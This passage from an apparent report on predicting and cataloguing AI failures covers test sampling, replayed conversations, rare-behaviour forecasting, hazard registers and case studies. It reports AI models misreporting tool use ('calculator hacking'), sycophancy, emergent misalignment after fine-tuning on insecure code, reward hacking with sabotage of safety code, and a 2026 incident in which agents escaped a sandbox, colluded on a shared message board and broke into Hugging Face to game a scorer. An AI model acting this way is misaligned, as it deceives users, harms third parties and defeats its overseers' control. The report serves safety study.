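All of these calculations treat the tests as a random sample of what users will do. An airline can come fairly close to such a sample for a baggage assistant by testing it on last year's questions. But people will invent uses for a general-purpose model after testing ends, and some will connect it to tools that did not exist during the tests.

Even a small mismatch between tests and real use can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 10,000 clean tests cover every kind of session except those in which Maya's assistant exchanges messages with another assistant, and these make up one in a thousand real sessions. The tests provide no information about these sessions, so in the worst case the assistant fails in all of them, adding 1,000 failures a day to the 300 that the rule of three allows. Another million clean tests of the kinds already covered would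 reduce the 300 to 3 but leave the 1,000 unchanged. The developer also can't tell from its tests whether the untested share is one in a thousand or one in ten.

A rare kind of session can also be missing from a perfectly fair sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that it is absent from m tests but turns up at least once in N real uses:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

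Here ε is the rare kind's share of sessions. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and a developer runs 2,000 tests before a first day of a million sessions, the developer has about a 98 percent chance of missing the rare kind in testing and then encountering it that day.

Red teaming creates the opposite mismatch, because red teamers find more failures per session than ordinary users would and change their approach after each success. Böhme's estimates stayed reasonably accurate with a fuzzer that also adapted, but they estimated the chance that the fuzzer's own next input would reveal something new. A developer that applied Good-Turing to its red team's records would learn roughly how much more the red team was likely to find. That is useful for deciding when to stop red teaming, but it is little help in predicting what the public would find.

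### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to take the tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the previous model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for new ones.

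The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

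In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their replay software and the software that users had, which engineers may be able to fix. But overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better than that assumption mainly where a rate had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

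Another advantage of replays is that the model is less likely to recognize them as tests. A detector model classified 5 percent of real conversations as tests and a similar share of replays, compared with at least 99 percent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests.

This is also one of the few attempts to quantify what an audit could have missed. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that the audit would probably have caught any new type that occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, or 29 a day at a million replies. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower for the same sample. The team's limit is higher because they assumed that the audit might miss a type that appeared fewer than ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types at once.

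The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times or more. There is little evidence for this. The team found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but they ran this check afterwards and it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. They warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on a new tool. A million replayed conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of showing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

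Researchers outside OpenAI can do something similar with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly good for data two years out of date, but WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may work less well for other companies' models.

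### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Extrapolation can sometimes predict failures that are too rare to appear in any of these samples. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. When that chance is small, a test that asks each question once will usually record a refusal and miss the risk.

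Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the most dangerous query in a much larger set. In an invented example, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
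|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

None of the first 1,000 queries would look alarming, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that works about once in every 60 attempts.

They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 percent across all the settings they tried for the most dangerous query. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high because it gives the developer false confidence.

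If forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and those rates might call for different release decisions. The method also depends on only ten data points, and Jones and colleagues did not test it beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but that assumption fails if attackers change their approach after seeing what the model refuses.

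Later work has made such estimates less laborious. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the risk from the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were reliable at different levels of harm. Many of the queries were rewordings of one another, so the two groups were about as similar as they could be.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They find the worst tenth of the responses, generate more prompts from the region that produced them, and repeat. If two stages each keep the worst tenth and 30 of the next 100 responses cross the failure threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce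 extremely long responses. But their prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and the estimated probabilities changed considerably when they changed the procedure. They state that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Researchers doing any of this forecasting must first specify the behaviour they are looking for. Jones and colleagues could estimate how often Claude would give dangerous instructions because they had already defined dangerous instructions. In ISO 21448's terms, they are looking for unknown situations in which a known hazard occurs. This search is valuable, since Boeing knew about a hazard but had the wrong rate for it. But it does not help find a behaviour that nobody has named yet.

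### Comparing one list with another

Instead of testing a model, someone could compare a hazard list with other people's lists. The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues first published it in August 2024, in *The AI Risk Repository*, and have updated it since. They searched for existing lists and classifications of AI risks and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, stopping when software indicated that the rest were unlikely to contain anything relevant. Of the 91 documents they read in full, 43 qualified, and they later added 31 more that experts suggested.

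The March 2026 version of their paper covers 1,725 risks from these 74 documents. The team classified the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment. They also sorted the risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance and loss of privacy.

Individual frameworks cover much less. When the first version came out, Slattery told TechCrunch that the average framework mentioned 34 percent of the 23 subdomains the team had at the time, or about eight. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 percent. This is partly because many authors never meant to cover everything. Someone writing about risks from chatbots, for example, has no reason to include factory robots. But a company that used one of these frameworks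 as its checklist would still have the same gaps.

Using the whole repository would be better. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that using a checklist significantly lowers the chance of overlooking a risk. They also warn that their own catalogue, designed for this purpose, is not exhaustive.

It is hard to tell from the repository's growth whether it is nearly complete. The first version had about 770 entries, and the total has since more than doubled. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the nine frameworks added in December 2025 alone brought about 200 new entries. Many entries describe the same problem in different ways, though, and the number of subdomains has risen only from 23 to 24. That small rise is weak evidence that the main kinds of risk are known, because a subdomain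 such as "false or misleading information" is broad enough to cover almost any new kind of error. A hazard that a hospital encounters could fit an existing subdomain even if nobody had described it before.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method can estimate a total number of hazards from two overlapping lists. If two teams search independently, the estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of items on both. At the blood-thinning clinic, the two workshops listed 61 and 72 risks and could have shared at most 30, so the estimated total is at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146. The workshops together would have found 103 of these and missed about 43.

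The calculation works only if finding a hazard on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. AI risk lists do not meet this condition, because the people who write them read the same papers, follow the same news and borrow from one another. If one company lists 40 hazards and a second company copies the list, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 40, or 40, so the two lists appear complete. Agreement among 74 frameworks could reflect 74 separate investigations or a handful of influential papers, and the repository does not show which.

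Even independent authors may all miss the same hazard if it is hard to imagine or has not had a chance to occur. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7 percent of frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3 percent mention the welfare of AI systems. A developer that kept only the risks found in most frameworks would have left out both.

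## Recent failures checked against the registers of their time

Comparing hazard lists cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from all of them, but an accident may. AI developers publish enough about their policies and tests that outsiders can often check, after a failure, whether the developer had been looking for that hazard.

### Four outcomes

Such a check can come out in four ways:

- Nobody had described the hazard. The ski-slope floodlights that dazzled Larch Air's pilots are an example.
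- Researchers had described the hazard, but the developer's list left it out. American process-safety rules similarly omitted many chemicals whose dangers were already in the literature.
- The developer had listed the hazard but had not tested for it, or had tested in a setting unlike the one where the failure happened. Boeing had considered a short circuit in a 787 battery cell, but assumed that the worst result would be smoke.
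- The developer had listed the hazard, tested for it and accepted the risk. Developers do this with invented facts, which they measure before releasing models that still produce them.

The outcomes call for different remedies. A wider search might reveal a hazard that nobody has described, but it would not help with one that staff wrote down and never tested.

Whether a failure was already on the list depends partly on how loosely someone reads the list. An entry as broad as "the model behaves badly" would cover every failure, while one that described a single incident in full would cover almost none. A fair standard is whether a tester could have learned from the entry what to look for. The answer also depends on which document counts as the list. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework for severe harms, a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and a set of tests that can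 block a release, but none of these is a hazard register in ICAO's sense.

Warnings are also much easier to recognize in hindsight, so only documents and evidence from before the failure should count. A method deserves little credit if it could have listed the hazard among a thousand others, unless something would have made that hazard stand out.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

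OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

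The update went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
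| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI relied on the good scores despite its testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault, because flattery can raise the ratings that the trial measured. A larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

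Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found sycophancy in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had also found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which is a reason to be careful about training on users' ratings. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The developer had therefore listed the hazard but not tested for it. If only the Preparedness Framework counts as the list, the hazard was known to researchers but unlisted.

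Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. OpenAI did at least some of this. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, includes sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better.

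The fourth view has the best evidence here, since testers noticed something before release and users' reactions exposed the fault within days. But the testers could not say what was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them. Whether overruling them was unreasonable at the time depends on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI could hardly have known how often that happened, because it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

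An analyst using guidewords could also have found the hazard. The design intention might be "a thumbs-up means the answer helped". Applying *other than* to it produces the deviation "a thumbs-up means the answer merely pleased the user", which the 2023 research would have made stand out. It would have been much harder to predict that the changes would do harm only in combination. Testing every combination of six changes, for example, would mean training 64 versions of the model.

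Starting from a defined use would have identified sycophancy as a hazard if OpenAI had chosen the right use. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage has nobody else in the conversation to disagree, so a workshop on that use would probably have listed an assistant that agrees too readily. OpenAI says that deeply personal advice was not a primary focus at the time, and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. A list of dangerous capabilities would have left sycophancy out, because it does not meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category.

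### Emergent misalignment

The next case comes from an experiment, so it did no harm to the public. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

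The model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders and harmful advice to someone who was merely bored. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had changed the model's behaviour in many unrelated areas. They found it by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they have learned.

They trained other copies of GPT-4o to find out what caused the change:

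| Training examples | What the comparison tests | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | The original finding | About 20 percent |
| Secure code | Whether any training on code has this effect | Practically none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Whether the flawed code itself is the cause | Practically none |
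| Conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests | Whether the model has simply lost its ability to refuse | Few, although this model accepted far more harmful requests |

The security-class comparison is the most informative because the code was the same, so the difference must have come from the context. The model plausibly learned something like "I am an assistant that harms people without telling them" from the original examples, but not from code that the user had openly asked for.

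The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On a wider set that they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The rate also varied a great deal by model. On the selected questions, it was around 5 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and close to zero for the small GPT-4o mini. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, it reached about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. A developer that had tested only a small model might have concluded that there was no problem.

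This case has unusually good evidence about what experts expected. Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Nazis and the hostility to humans. The survey avoided hindsight bias, the tendency of people who already know a result to say they would have predicted it.

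Some earlier work had come close to describing this effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's refusals, and that even harmless training data could weaken them. Losing refusals is different from volunteering hostility, as the last row of the table shows. A 2023 forum essay on the "Waluigi effect" had speculated that training a model to play a good character makes its opposite easier to bring out. That fits the result fairly well, but it wouldn't have led a tester to look for trouble after training on insecure code. The broad effect is therefore a reasonable example of a hazard that nobody had described.

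In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. They also saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so the near-zero result for GPT-4o mini did not mean that small models were immune.

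In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. Because they changed the suspected cause directly, this is better evidence than a correlation. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

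In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then found a version of this effect that did not need deliberately bad examples of behaviour. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 percent of the time. By late 2025, developers had published evidence that rewarding a model for cheating could make it behave badly well beyond the tasks where it cheated.

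Before February 2025, only an open-ended search had much chance of finding all this, and that is how it was found. Someone who started from how the model would be used would have described a coding assistant and listed insecure code as the hazard, with no reason to ask the assistant about ruling the world. Tests of dangerous capabilities would also have missed it, because the change was in how the model tended to behave.

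The structured methods do somewhat better than the survey might suggest. Applying *as well as* to the intention "fine-tuning teaches the model the customer's task" gives the deviation that fine-tuning also changes something else. A team could write that down without knowing what the change might be, and conclude that someone should repeat the general behaviour tests after every fine-tuning. Those tests would need to include the right sort of question, though, and even then they might miss the change. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and those models seemed normal whenever it was absent.

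### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It gave AI agents practice tasks in an isolated environment, without the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

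OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack. They divided up the work and together reached milestones that no single agent could have reached.

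Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. Many agents already had the answers by then but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

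METR's inquiry is valuable because OpenAI did not pay for it, but the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

#### What OpenAI had listed

Parts of this were clearly on OpenAI's lists. In the cybersecurity entry of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had warned since April 2025 that models able to get around sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. At the High threshold, it required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The entry did not lead to stronger protection, perhaps because it is easy to think that evaluating a research prototype does not count as deployment.

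OpenAI had also included loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, defining it partly as a model evading its developer's controls. Most of the framework's levels for that risk were exploratory, and it covered internal models only in some cases. Stelling and colleagues had found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the twelve companies they rated, most of which described research they hoped to do.

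Neither document had a category for many equal agents, each meant to run alone, finding one another and pooling their work. The nearest entry in the Preparedness Framework was "colluding with oversight models", which means a model conspiring with the AI that supervises it. The loss-of-control levels described what a single model can do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had described this kind of hazard, listing collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail. The European code of practice also includes collusion with other AI systems among the propensities developers should consider. But few of the frameworks in the MIT repository covered such risks, so OpenAI's omission was typical.

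The incident therefore falls under at least two outcomes. OpenAI had listed escape from a test environment as a hazard and had tested this environment, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. Researchers knew about cooperation among isolated agents, but OpenAI's categories did not include it.

#### Warnings before July

Nobody needed an unusual imagination to suspect cooperation by the end of June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe these signs:

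- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the board during a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail. Staff made repairs that also wiped the board, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not understand that the agents had been communicating.

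The agents set up a new board on 8 July and began the main attack on 11 July, two weeks after the alert. The on-call staff seem to have made a quick operational decision on 27 June. This looks a little like the outcome in which a developer knows about a hazard and accepts it, but accepting a risk properly means estimating it and having someone with the authority approve it. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

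#### Which view would have helped

The first view holds up surprisingly well here. Although ChatGPT has no fixed operating context, OpenAI's test environment had one. OpenAI had built it, chosen the tasks and decided who would respond to alerts, so it could have written a system description as detailed as Larch Air's. That description would have included a rule that agents must not communicate and, under interfaces, an internal service that they all shared. Comparing the rule with the service is much like comparing the timetable with the snow crew's rota. The environment offered the agents very few tools, so a shared one should have been noticeable without hindsight. In describing the risks that its network controls addressed, OpenAI mentions unauthorised outside connections and poor visibility of what models were doing, but not contact between agents.

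STPA would have directed attention to the people who could stop an evaluation. "The responder does not stop the run when it has become dangerous" is a standard unsafe control action, and an analyst looking for its causes would examine what the responder knows and whom they tell. That is close to what went wrong on 27 June and 5 July. An analyst who drew each agent as a separate system, as the design intended, could still have missed the cooperation between them.

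Tests of dangerous capabilities gave OpenAI good reason to worry about hacking, so the second view was partly right. But the hazard arose during such a test. OpenAI had removed the safeguards and given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. A score for one agent would also have understated what hundreds could do together.

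Monitoring found the problem several times, which supports the fourth view's claim about finding hazards but not the assumption that someone will then act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the failure to act. OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but engineers had improved the software using what they learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

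#### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. In its technical report, OpenAI also set out plans to train and test models on how they deal with other agents, and to audit them for kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests miss. Under its planned rules for escalating incidents, unauthorised coordination between agents would trigger escalation, so the hazard is now effectively on a list. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would also revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect the settings in which future models will operate.

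These changes would help prevent a repeat. Only the plan to audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour is aimed mainly at new kinds of failure, and its value will depend on how much time and freedom the auditors get.

### Comparing the cases

| Failure | Hazard | Outcome | What revealed it | View with the best claim to have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A model that tries too hard to please | Listed but not tested | Testers' unease, then users | Fourth, with some support for the third |
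| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | Narrow training changes behaviour broadly | Unknown to anyone | Researchers asking unrelated questions | Fourth |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents leave their test environment | Listed, but the tests missed unknown flaws | Security monitoring | First, applied to the test environment |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolated agents cooperate | Known to researchers but not in OpenAI's categories | Staff who saw the message board | First, with some support for the third |

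The last column involves judgement, and the evidence behind it is uneven. The fourth view gets credit for things people noticed, while the first and third get credit for analyses that nobody is known to have carried out, which makes it easy to imagine those analyses going well.

These cases can't show that most failures come from ignoring what people already know, even though only one of the four hazards was new to everyone. Even in a random sample of three failures, finding one that nobody had described would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for the true share of such failures. These three are not a random sample, since all of them involve OpenAI's models and they are well known partly because the people involved published long accounts. A company that published less would be harder to check, and might have a worse record.

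The larger gap is in the evidence about hazards that developers caught. If a developer lists a hazard, finds it in testing and fixes it, outsiders usually hear nothing. Without knowing how many hazards were caught this way, they can't judge whether three failures is a good or poor record for the registers. GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices is one of the few caught hazards that a developer has described in any detail.

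More records are starting to appear. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and METR wants companies to log them systematically. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for disclosing misalignment, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. To show how well hazard lists work, such logs would also have to include the problems developers caught before release and the date each hazard was first listed.
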